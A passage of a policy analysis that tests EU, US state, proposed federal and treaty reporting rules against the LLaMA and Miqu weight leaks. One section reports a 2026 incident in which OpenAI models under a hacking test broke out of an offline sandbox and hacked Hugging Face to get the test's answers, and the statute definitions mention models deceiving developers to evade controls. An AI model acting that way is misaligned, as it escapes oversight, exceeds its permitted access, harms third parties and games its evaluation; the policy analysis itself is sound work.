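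The largest LLaMA model would probably not have been exempt when it leaked. Touvron and colleagues reported that it scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Flan-T5-XXL, the best of the open-weight models in their comparison, scored 55.1%. The Code applies the comparison to each version separately, and LLaMA's two smaller models scored only 35.1% and 46.9%. By this test, Meta would have had to protect only the two larger models, although all four were in the same torrent. Other tests would have given a different result, and Commitment 6 does not specify which to use.

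Miqu was probably not exempt either, though the evidence is weaker. It scored higher on EQ-Bench than any open-weight model, but EQ-Bench measures only how well a model predicts emotions. Qwen-72B, whose weights Alibaba had published two months earlier, might have scored higher than Miqu on a test of general knowledge.

It is unclear whether a leaked model counts as publicly available. The exemption refers to models whose weights "are publicly available for download" and does not require the developer to have published them. Read literally, this wording includes LLaMA from 3 March 2023. The purpose of the exemption supports the same reading, because a thief has equally little reason to steal an inferior model whether the better one was leaked or officially released.

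But the Code uses a separate phrase for leaks, "unauthorised releases", which suggests that "publicly available" refers to deliberate publication. Counting leaked weights as publicly available would also have odd results. Commitment 6 requires a company to protect a model's weights until they become publicly available, so a leak would end the company's duty to protect the leaked model. It would also free every other signatory from protecting any less capable model. If the leaked model were among the best in the world, the leak could remove most of the industry's security commitments under the Code.

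## US state laws that require injury before a leak is reportable

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models that requires developers to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if someone has died or been injured as a result. Nobody is known to have been hurt because of the LLaMA or Miqu leak, so these laws would not have required a report of either, even if the models had been large enough to be covered. California's law took effect in January 2026 and the other two start on 1 January 2027. Both leaks happened before then, so this test is again hypothetical.

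### What the three laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term in the same way. It covers four kinds of event:

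- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident where the model does something like help make a biological weapon
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
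- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The laws differ in their deadlines and in who receives the reports. The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

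| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

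The 24-hour reports go to the police or whichever other authority suits the danger.

### First pass: a threshold of 10^26 operations

The laws cover "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training the largest LLaMA model took about 0.55% of that. Retraining also counts toward the threshold, but Miqu would have reached only about 1.2% of it even if Mistral's retraining added 750 billion tokens.

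A company that has trained one frontier model does not have to report leaks of its smaller ones, because the definition covers only the weights of a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily, even though such incidents cannot meet the definition. Members of the public can also send reports in all three states, so anyone who saw the LLaMA torrent could have told an agency about it, though the agency would not have had to read the report.

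Researchers, customers and websites have no duty to report a leak. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or host other companies' models are not frontier developers. The reporting duty therefore would not cover Hugging Face or the customer whose employee leaked Miqu.

A company in Mistral's position might also not have to report a leak. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a company that licensed a frontier model and retrained it lightly would probably not qualify. If the retrained version leaked, the original developer might have to report the leak, but only if that version still counted as one of its own models.

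### Second pass: the injury condition

If both models had been above the threshold, the first half of the definition would have fit the leaks better than the European wording does, because it covers unauthorised access to weights without mentioning secure storage or whose computer they were on. Everyone who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent without Meta's approval had unauthorised access to its weights, and the same was true of Miqu.

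The LLaMA and Miqu leaks do not meet the injury requirement, because no documented misuse of either model injured anyone. A developer that knew of no injury would not have had to report either leak.

The injury condition also delays the reporting deadline. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model in January and the developer notices within a day. In June a criminal uses the copy in an attack that injures someone, and in September investigators tell the developer that the attacker used its model. No critical safety incident occurs until June, and the developer has no reason to believe one has occurred until September. New York's 72-hour reporting period would start in September, eight months after the theft, and would never start if investigators did not identify the model.

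The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident. Read literally, the rule would not apply even if a developer knew that a terrorist group had stolen its model and expected the group to attack. An agency might read the rule more broadly, because the literal reading would cover stolen weights only when someone had already been hurt and further injuries were imminent.

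Without the injury condition, the reports would have been due on these dates:

| Deadline | LLaMA, from posting | LLaMA, from acknowledgement | Miqu, from posting | Miqu, from acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger, 24 hours | 4 March 2023 | 7 March 2023 | 29 January 2024 | 1 February 2024 |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 6 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 | 31 January 2024 | 3 February 2024 |
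| California, 15 days | 18 March 2023 | 21 March 2023 | 12 February 2024 | 15 February 2024 |

California's deadline is too long to be of much use for a public leak. By 18 March 2023 people had been running LLaMA on laptops for a week, and by 21 March Meta had sent its copyright notice to GitHub. The shorter deadlines would at least have gotten a report to an official while the first copies were spreading.

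It is unclear what the official would have done with Meta's report. None of the laws gives the recipient power over the websites that host leaked files. The agencies can pass a report on to other parts of government, which is probably the most useful thing they could have done here. But a report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, so Meta could have complied without mentioning that the torrent contained the leaker's download link.

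The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public would get only an anonymised annual summary, and California must produce the first one by 1 January 2027.

A developer could still bind itself to report a leak that hurt nobody. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework covering how they protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in it are legally binding in California, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Meta had promised in its framework to tell the state about any leak of weights, it would have had to do so. But nothing requires a company to make that promise. Mistral, which was less than a year old when Miqu leaked, would have been far too small to need a framework.

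### Earlier drafts without the injury condition

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on reporting leaks, would have required developers to report them even if no one was injured. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as reportable. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General after learning of an incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

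Both leaks would still have fallen outside the scope of SB 1047, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also required training to cost more than $100 million at market prices. Training the largest LLaMA model took about a million processor-hours, which would cost about $1.5 million at the $1.50 an hour that one early user paid to rent the same kind of processor.

The list of events would have fitted both leaks well if the models had been in scope. "Misappropriation" describes well a researcher or a customer's employee giving away a licensed copy, and the people who used Meta's exposed link gained unauthorised access.

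But SB 1047 required reporting only if an incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. Probably neither leak met that test. Critics worried that nobody fully knew what LLaMA could do, which is a reason for concern but doesn't demonstrate an increased risk. The case for reporting Miqu is even weaker, because Llama 2 and Mixtral were already public.

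The two conditions lead to different results for a more dangerous model. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and someone steals the weights. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours because the theft demonstrably increased the risk of harm. SB 53 doesn't require a report unless the theft results in someone being hurt.

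SB 1047 also had a gap that the Miqu leak exposes. A company that retrained a covered model counted as the developer of the result only if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the retrained model was a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer had to report incidents only for derivatives it controlled. If Llama 2 had been a covered model and Mistral had retrained it below those thresholds, Mistral would not have been a developer and Meta would not have controlled Miqu, so possibly nobody would have had to report the leak.

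An early version of SB 53 had the widest trigger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, lists unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights as reportable with no further condition. The developer would have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General. If the bill had covered Meta and Mistral, both leaks would have been reportable by the dates in the last row of the table above.

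The July version also applied its compute threshold to the company rather than the leaked model, so a company that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to report incidents with any of its foundation models. This would not have covered the LLaMA leak in March 2023, because Meta had almost certainly trained nothing that large. But if a model the size of LLaMA leaked from a company that now has a model above the threshold, the July version would have required a report and the final law does not.

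New York's bill, the RAISE Act, went through a similar change. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours (MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). These incidents could include breaches by outside attackers (eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*). This version appears to have followed SB 1047 closely, listing theft and inadvertent release of weights and requiring evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If so, the two leaks would probably have gone unreported, as under SB 1047.

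### How the injury condition spread

There seems to be no public explanation of why California added the injury condition. The bill did not include it in mid-July 2025, but the law that Newsom signed on 29 September did. The California Legislature's *SB 53* dates a major rewrite to 5 September, so legislators probably added the condition then.

In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations with what the Assembly committee called "a light-touch approach". Under that approach, a trigger that covered any unauthorised access to any foundation model was an obvious thing to cut.

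SB 53 still contains part of the wider version. Its section on whistleblowers has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which covers foundation models of any size and counts "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as injury. The theft of weights might well meet this definition, although the owner still has its own copy. But the definition only helps decide which employees the section protects and doesn't create a duty to report.

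New York took the injury requirement from California. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). City & State (2025) reported that legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the clause on reasonable belief in the compromise. Most of the rest, including the definition of an incident, came from California's law.

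This was a poor trade for weight leaks. The legislators shortened the deadline by 12 days but accepted an injury requirement that can delay a report by months or mean that none is required.

Illinois then largely modelled its law on the other two (Wilson Sonsini (2026)), so the shared condition is weak evidence that three legislatures thought about stolen weights and decided that only injuries mattered. The condition also may not last. Each law lets developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict, and a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require reports in a wider range of cases.

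### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a real incident tested the definition, though it was not a weight leak. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models, one of them unreleased, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and hacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's answers.

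In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked this incident against the three state laws, of which only California's was in force. Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, which ruled out every kind of reportable incident except deception by a model. To qualify, the models must have deceived OpenAI outside a test designed to make them do so, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought each of these conditions was arguable and the last was the hardest to meet, and concluded that OpenAI might well have had no duty to report.

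They object that officials need reports to judge whether an incident shows a serious risk, so a law shouldn't make reporting depend on that judgment. They add that if companies report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little it doesn't already know. They argue that, at the very least, model theft and loss of control should be reportable "even in the absence of harm".

The argument that these laws reveal little about leaks applies only partly to LLaMA and Miqu. Both leaks were public from the first day, so a report would have been useful mainly for details the companies hadn't disclosed. The argument is much stronger for a secret theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it quietly, the developer might be the only other party that knew, and the state laws would let the developer keep the theft secret indefinitely.

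### The case for a high bar

One reasonable argument against requiring companies to report every incident involving model weights is the burden. Without a condition about harm, "unauthorised access" could include an engineer opening a folder after their permission had lapsed, and "modification" could include someone starting a training run on the wrong copy. A company would need lawyers to decide which of these incidents to report, and a cautious company would report them all. A small state office could then miss a serious theft among hundreds of reports of harmless mistakes. The legislature's findings in SB 53 also mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

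Another argument is that early reports can be wrong or do damage. Three days after a leak, a company may not know whether the files are genuine or how they got out. If the weakness hasn't been fixed, reporting it reveals it to more people, and the agency may forward the report to others. Answering officials' questions can also take engineers away from fixing the weakness.

A duty to report can also discourage a company from monitoring for thefts, because a developer that discovers fewer thefts has fewer to report. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar worry about risk assessments, and suggest minimum requirements so that a company gains nothing by skipping them. Minimum requirements would presumably work for monitoring too.

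These are good arguments against requiring reports of all unauthorised access, but they are much weaker against requiring reports of the confirmed copying of a frontier model. Only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations, the required statement can be a few sentences long, and as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft, so the reports would be unlikely to overwhelm anyone. A law could keep the injury condition for access and modification and drop it for copying.

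Requiring an injury before a leak is reportable is an odd way to address worries about how soon companies must disclose and in how much detail. Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a minimal notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the incident. They would also allow more time for many less urgent incidents, and they want clear rules on confidentiality.

New York might be able to try some of this without a new law, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. A developer would probably object that the office cannot use that power to require reports of thefts that the legislature left out of the law.

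## The US federal bill of June 2026 and its seven-day deadline

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require AI developers to report the theft of certain models' weights within seven days, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 25 June 2026. Congress has not passed it, so applying it to LLaMA and Miqu is even more hypothetical than applying the European and state rules, which are already law or an approved code.

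### The bill and its competitors

The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Moran introduced it, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, became cosponsors in August, when PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed no roll-call votes. The bill appears not to have advanced since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

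Other members of Congress have competing proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) names Jay Obernolte first), would cut the deadline to 72 hours. Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models (POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)), though a shutdown order would do little about leaked copies.

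The Trump administration has started building a reporting channel without waiting for Congress. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that in October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an AI system gets around its operator's controls. A person uploading weights would not count as a control incident, but Michael's process is also meant to cover breaches and hacks, so it might cover a leak.

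Some members of Congress doubt that new laws are needed. At a House hearing on 2 December, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said that fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers are already illegal, and asked where those laws fall short. Two witnesses at the same hearing called for more incident reporting, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Theft laws fall short for weight leaks because they punish the thief but do not require the developer to tell anyone. The general disclosure laws that Merken and Scarcella describe mostly protect investors and people whose personal data a company has exposed.

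### Which models the Secretary would cover

The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and designate them. The bill sets no compute threshold. The Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to make the designations, so if it became law on 3 January 2027, it might cover no models until 2 July.

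A Secretary probably would not have designated LLaMA or Miqu. The Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model can do the things the bill makes reportable, or presents a significant risk of them. Most of these are dangerous capabilities, such as helping people build biological weapons or automating AI research, and nobody had shown that either model had them.

The reportable events also include the theft of weights, which was an obvious risk for LLaMA because Meta was sending it to outside researchers. Read literally, the bill would therefore make careless sharing a reason to designate a model. But the model would still have to pose a significant risk to the country or the public, and LLaMA's critics mostly predicted spam and phishing.

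Meta announced LLaMA only a week before it leaked, so if the Secretary had to name each model in a regulation, none could have been ready in time. A regulation that described a class of models by their capabilities could cover a new model from its first day. The bill uses the word "thresholds", which suggests a class, but it defines a covered model as one the Secretary has designated. The Secretary's regulations would have to settle whether models are covered by class or by name.

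### Mistral as a developer

If the Secretary had designated Miqu as a covered model, Mistral would have been a covered developer, because the bill includes anyone who "develops or trains" a covered model and Mistral had trained Miqu, even though it started from Llama 2. Unlike in the EU, Mistral's status would not have depended on whether it used more than a third of the original training compute.

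Under a second clause, a company that substantially modifies a covered model, including by fine-tuning it, counts as a developer if the Secretary determines that the modification causes the model to meet a threshold. This is circular, since a covered model should already have met a threshold. The clause also does not apply to a company that makes a harmless model dangerous, because the original model was not covered. The Secretary could still designate the dangerous version, and the company would then be covered for having trained it.

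If Llama 2 had been the only designated model, Mistral would have had to report the Miqu leak only if the Secretary had made that determination about its retraining. But Meta might have had to report it, because the duty applies when "a covered model developer" learns of reportable activity "related to a covered model", and Miqu was arguably related to Llama 2. The bill does not require the model to be the developer's own, so on the same reading every covered developer that heard about the theft of a rival's weights would have to tell Commerce. Moran probably didn't intend this, and the Secretary, who must minimise duplication under the bill, could rule it out.

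The customer whose employee leaked Miqu would have had no duty, unless it had itself developed or substantially modified a covered model.

### Whether the wording fits a lawful holder

The bill requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights, theft or attempted theft of them, and "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated or materially compromised". They must also report a model that seems to be trying to copy out weights on its own. The duty to report does not depend on a death or an injury, which is the main difference from the state laws.

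An attempt counts only if the developer reasonably assesses that it had "a credible prospect of obtaining" something, presumably the weights. The wording is clumsy, but the limit is useful because large developers probably receive phishing emails every day. Developers would also have to report a near miss if it would have posed a serious risk and something other than their own safeguards prevented it. For example, a researcher might leave a dangerous model on an open server that nobody happens to find. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that state and European rules also cover near misses.

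The term "unauthorized access" does not fit the two leakers well, because both apparently had permission to hold the files. A company could cite *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case about a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal anti-hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his purpose. By analogy, an approved researcher who misuses a licensed copy has broken the licence but has not gained unauthorised access.

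That argument would not cover the people who later downloaded the files, because neither company had approved their access and the bill does not require the access to take place on the developer's computers. In the notes shawwn published with the download script, Presser, who used the exposed link, conceded that knowingly using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal.

Whether the weights were "exfiltrated" is less clear, because the bill does not define the word. It would cover both uploads if it means copying weights out of anywhere they are authorised to be, but neither if it means taking them out of the developer's own systems, since Meta and Mistral had sent the files out themselves. The bill avoids the European Code's awkward phrase "secure storage". Weights that anyone can download are also "materially compromised" in the usual security sense, which includes the loss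 of secrecy. Mistral might have argued that it had already distributed the model "quite openly", in Mensch's words, but he also called the upload a leak.

Both leaks would therefore probably have been reportable if the models had been covered. The safest basis is that strangers gained unauthorised access, because this does not depend on what the leaker was allowed to do.

### Quantised copies

The bill defines weights as parameters, numerical values or other internal artifacts that are enough to reproduce a model, substantially reproduce it, or "enable the operational use of the model". Miqu's files almost certainly meet this definition, because people could run them despite their reduced precision. Even if "the model" meant only the full-precision original, as Mistral could have argued, a quantised copy that performed as well as Miqu did would substantially reproduce it.

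The definition works less well for parts of a model. Neither half of a model's files nor a file of differences from a base model (a delta) can run by itself. Stealing half the files would probably count as attempted theft, but a stolen delta might not count as weights at all, even if the thief could freely download the base model and combine the two.

### When Meta and Mistral could have believed it

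The seven days start when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. This seems to require that someone at the company actually believes it. Under New York's law, the reporting period can start earlier, once a developer has facts that would support a reasonable belief, even if nobody there has formed that belief. A company that left obvious warnings unread could therefore be better off under the federal bill.

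Evidence of exfiltration is itself reportable, however, so a developer only needs to know that such evidence exists, even if it isn't sure that its weights have escaped. The pull request on Meta's GitHub page that offered a torrent of LLaMA's weights was such evidence, and it probably appeared on the posting date or soon after. If a Meta employee responsible for the page read it on the posting date, 3 March 2023, the seven-day period could have started then, before anyone had checked the files. If nobody read it, the next possible start is 5 March, when the exposed download link stopped working, though an automatic limit may have cut it off. By 6 March Meta was asking Hugging Face to remove copies and could hardly have denied believing that there was a leak.

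Mistral's case depends on how seriously it took public guesses. On 28 January 2024 the prompt format was only weak evidence, but by 30 January users had published answers that closely matched Mistral Medium's. According to VentureBeat, one theory circulating before Mensch's post was that an employee or customer had gone rogue. Many of those guessing thought the model might be Mistral Medium itself. Mistral could easily have seen that this was wrong and might have dismissed the whole story for a day, but it could also have checked the files against the retrained Llama 2 it had given customers.

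| Possible start of the clock | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA posted, with a torrent link soon on Meta's GitHub page | 3 March 2023 | 10 March 2023 |
| Exposed LLaMA link stops working | 5 March 2023 | 12 March 2023 |
| Meta asks Hugging Face to remove copies | 6 March 2023 | 13 March 2023 |
| Miqu posted | 28 January 2024 | 4 February 2024 |
| Users compare Miqu with Mistral Medium | 30 January 2024 | 6 February 2024 |
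| Mensch confirms the leak | 31 January 2024 | 7 February 2024 |

The Secretary could set a deadline shorter than seven days and would have to require faster reports of any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Neither leak obviously posed such a risk.

The Secretary could fine a developer that missed the deadline up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would be a separate violation. If Meta's report had been due on 13 March and the company had still filed nothing by 6 June, when the two senators wrote to Zuckerberg, the report would have been 85 days late and the maximum fine would have been $170 million. The Secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was, so the actual fine would presumably have been much smaller.

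### What would happen to the report

A report must describe the incident and say roughly when the developer discovered it. It must also identify any known or suspected culprit, method of attack and failed safeguard, and describe possible effects on national security or public safety. The developer can leave out what it does not yet know but must supplement the report as it learns more.

This list would have produced better reports than the state laws' "short and plain statement". Meta would have had to give its discovery date, which the senators never asked for, and name the applicant whose link was in the torrent if Meta had traced them. Mistral would have had to identify the customer's employee if it knew who that was. The list does not explicitly include the date of the first posting, the other lawful holders or the digital fingerprints of the files, but the Secretary could add them.

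Commerce could pass a report to other federal agencies, including law enforcement and intelligence. That would probably have been its most useful step, because the FBI could have investigated the leakers and sought records from the hosting companies. The bill gives Commerce subpoena and other powers only to enforce the reporting duty, so it could not have used them to make a website remove the weights. Even with such powers, Commerce would have been too late to stop the spread by 10 March 2023.

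Commerce would also have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about some reports. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, emphasises the 48-hour notice for the most serious incidents. For other incidents, the bill gives Commerce 30 days from the developer's supplemental report, so Congress might never hear of a minor leak if the developer sent only one report.

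If Meta had sent a supplement on 20 March 2023, notice would have been due by 19 April, 48 days before the senators' letter. Blumenthal and Hawley still might not have received the notice. They led the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law in the Senate, and even the chair of the full committee is not among the ten recipients.

### Secrecy and limits on use

The public could not obtain the reports under federal or state records laws. No one could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or take enforcement action against that developer. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for responding to risks to national security or public safety.

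The case for these protections is that they encourage honesty. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours for early, candid reports. The bill's protection covers only the developer, so prosecutors could still use a report from Meta against the person who leaked LLaMA.

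But the protection may be too broad. If Mistral had reported that it gave every customer the same unmarked copy, an agency might be unable to use that admission to demand better controls unless it could show that doing so would prevent a risk to security or safety, which would be difficult for an old model like Miqu. The bill does allow legal action based on independent evidence, which was plentiful for the two public leaks, but after a secret theft the developer's report might be the only evidence.

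### Reaching a French company

The bill would clearly apply to Meta, which is American, but it may not apply to Mistral, which is French. Its definition of a developer covers "any person or entity" and has no territorial limit, but American courts presume that a law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The bill mentions foreign territory only when it allows the Secretary to investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law". Commerce could point to American customers or to the copy on Hugging Face, an American company, but it is unclear whether a court would find either sufficient.

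The Attorney General could sue Mistral for an unpaid fine, but enforcement would depend largely on the company's assets and customers in the United States. A subpoena might also conflict with a 1968 French law that restricts giving foreign authorities commercial or technical information for use as evidence. Even so, Mistral might well have reported the leak voluntarily.

If it had, Commerce could have learned which customer leaked a French company's model without having to tell any French authority. The bill's sharing clause covers only US federal agencies, and no clause requires Commerce to notify another government.

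## Notice between governments on nuclear and health models

No AI agreement in force appears to require one government to tell another about leaked weights. The closest is an alert channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, but neither country has publicly promised to send any particular warning through it. Older treaties require governments to warn each other about nuclear accidents, stolen nuclear material and outbreaks of disease. These treaties were all in force when LLaMA and Miqu leaked, but none covers AI models, so they offer only an analogy for how a duty to report leaked weights might have worked.

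### Proposals for governments to warn each other

The United States and China announced their channel after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI means "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used the same phrase but with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

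In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. Public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so the channel has no treaty behind it.

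If the channel had existed in March 2023, the United States could have used it to tell China about the LLaMA leak, but nothing public suggests that it would have had to. The channel would not have helped with the Miqu leak, because France is not part of it.

The talks are meant partly to avoid misunderstandings, and a warning about stolen weights could help with that. If criminals used a stolen American model to attack Chinese hospitals, China might suspect the US government. An earlier warning about the theft would give China a reason to consider other explanations. Neither leak came close to causing a crisis like that.

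The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, but it is unclear whether governments would have to tell each other or companies would have to tell governments. Proposed treaties on advanced AI may go further, but they don't bind any government.

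Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States and its close allies should exchange selected information about AI security incidents. They point to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which allows this with outside countries that have confidentiality agreements with the European Commission and EU member states. Under such an agreement, European officials could have told American officials what Mistral reported about Miqu, but would not have had to.

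### A release that crosses a border

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Sweden had detected the fallout. Five months later, countries adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986).

The duty to notify applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country responsible for the facility or activity must "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the countries that are or may be "physically affected". It must then promptly send whatever details it has, including the cause and how it expects the accident to develop.

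Applying the convention to a leak means replacing radioactive material with weights and radiological safety with public safety. The United States would then have been responsible for LLaMA, because Meta is American, and France for Miqu. The convention also covers the activities of any person under a country's jurisdiction, so the countries where the leakers lived, which are not publicly known, might have had the same duty.

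Both leaks could count as accidents because neither company intended the release. A government could object that somebody uploaded the files on purpose, but a treaty on leaks that excluded deliberate uploads would miss most leaks. The leaks meet the border condition more easily, since anyone abroad could download the files within minutes. That condition would also cover weights that a thief had copied but not yet posted, because the convention applies to a release that "may" cross a border.

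Safety significance is the most doubtful condition. For LLaMA, an American official could have argued that the words "could be" require only a possibility and that nobody fully knew what the model could do. A colleague could have replied that critics mostly predicted spam and phishing. The argument for safety significance is weaker for Miqu because Llama 2 and Mixtral were already public. Nuclear officials can measure radiation and compare it with a limit, but model weights have no agreed equivalent, so two governments could easily disagree about the same leak.

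A government could have avoided that argument by using Article 3, which lets countries give notice of accidents that fall outside the duty to notify. Voluntary notice would have suited the Miqu leak well.

The convention requires notice "forthwith", which sets no exact deadline. A strict reading would require notice on the day the government learned of the leak. The US government could have learned of the LLaMA leak from press coverage alone by 7 March 2023, when Vice reported it. France could have learned of the Miqu leak from Mensch's public post on 31 January 2024.

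The list of recipients works badly for both leaks. Officials can use distance and weather to work out which countries fallout may reach. Leaked weights are files on a disk and don't physically affect the country they arrive in, so no country would qualify under a literal reading of "physically affected", while a looser reading would include every country with an internet connection.

The IAEA's role is the more useful part of the convention for a leak that reaches every country. A country can notify the agency, which must immediately inform the convention's parties, the agency's member states and any other country that may be affected. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all times. With a similar agency for AI, the United States could have sent one message about LLaMA instead of nearly 200.

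### Weights as stolen material

The treaty on stolen nuclear material seems closer to the two leaks, because a person caused each leak. Article 5 of the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) applies to "theft, robbery or any other unlawful taking" and to a credible threat of it. A government must take appropriate steps to inform other countries "as soon as possible". This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, so a treaty with this wording would avoid the main weakness of the US state laws.

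It is less clear that either leaker "took" anything, because both already held the files lawfully. Article 7 of the convention lists embezzlement as a separate crime from theft. Embezzlement means misusing property entrusted to you, which fairly describes what both leakers did. A government that wanted to stay silent could argue that the drafters knew the word "embezzlement" and left it out of Article 5.

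That argument is weak because "any other unlawful taking" looks like a catch-all. It would be absurd if the government did not have to warn anyone when a nuclear plant worker walked out with plutonium entrusted to them. The same reading would cover a researcher or a customer's employee who gave away weights entrusted to them.

A bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. If someone takes plutonium, the owner has less of it, and a warning can help police or border guards find what was taken. Article 5 therefore deals with recovering and returning the material. Meta and Mistral still had their weights after the leaks, and nobody could have returned the other copies. Other governments could still have helped trace the leaker, obtain records from websites or ask hosts to remove files.

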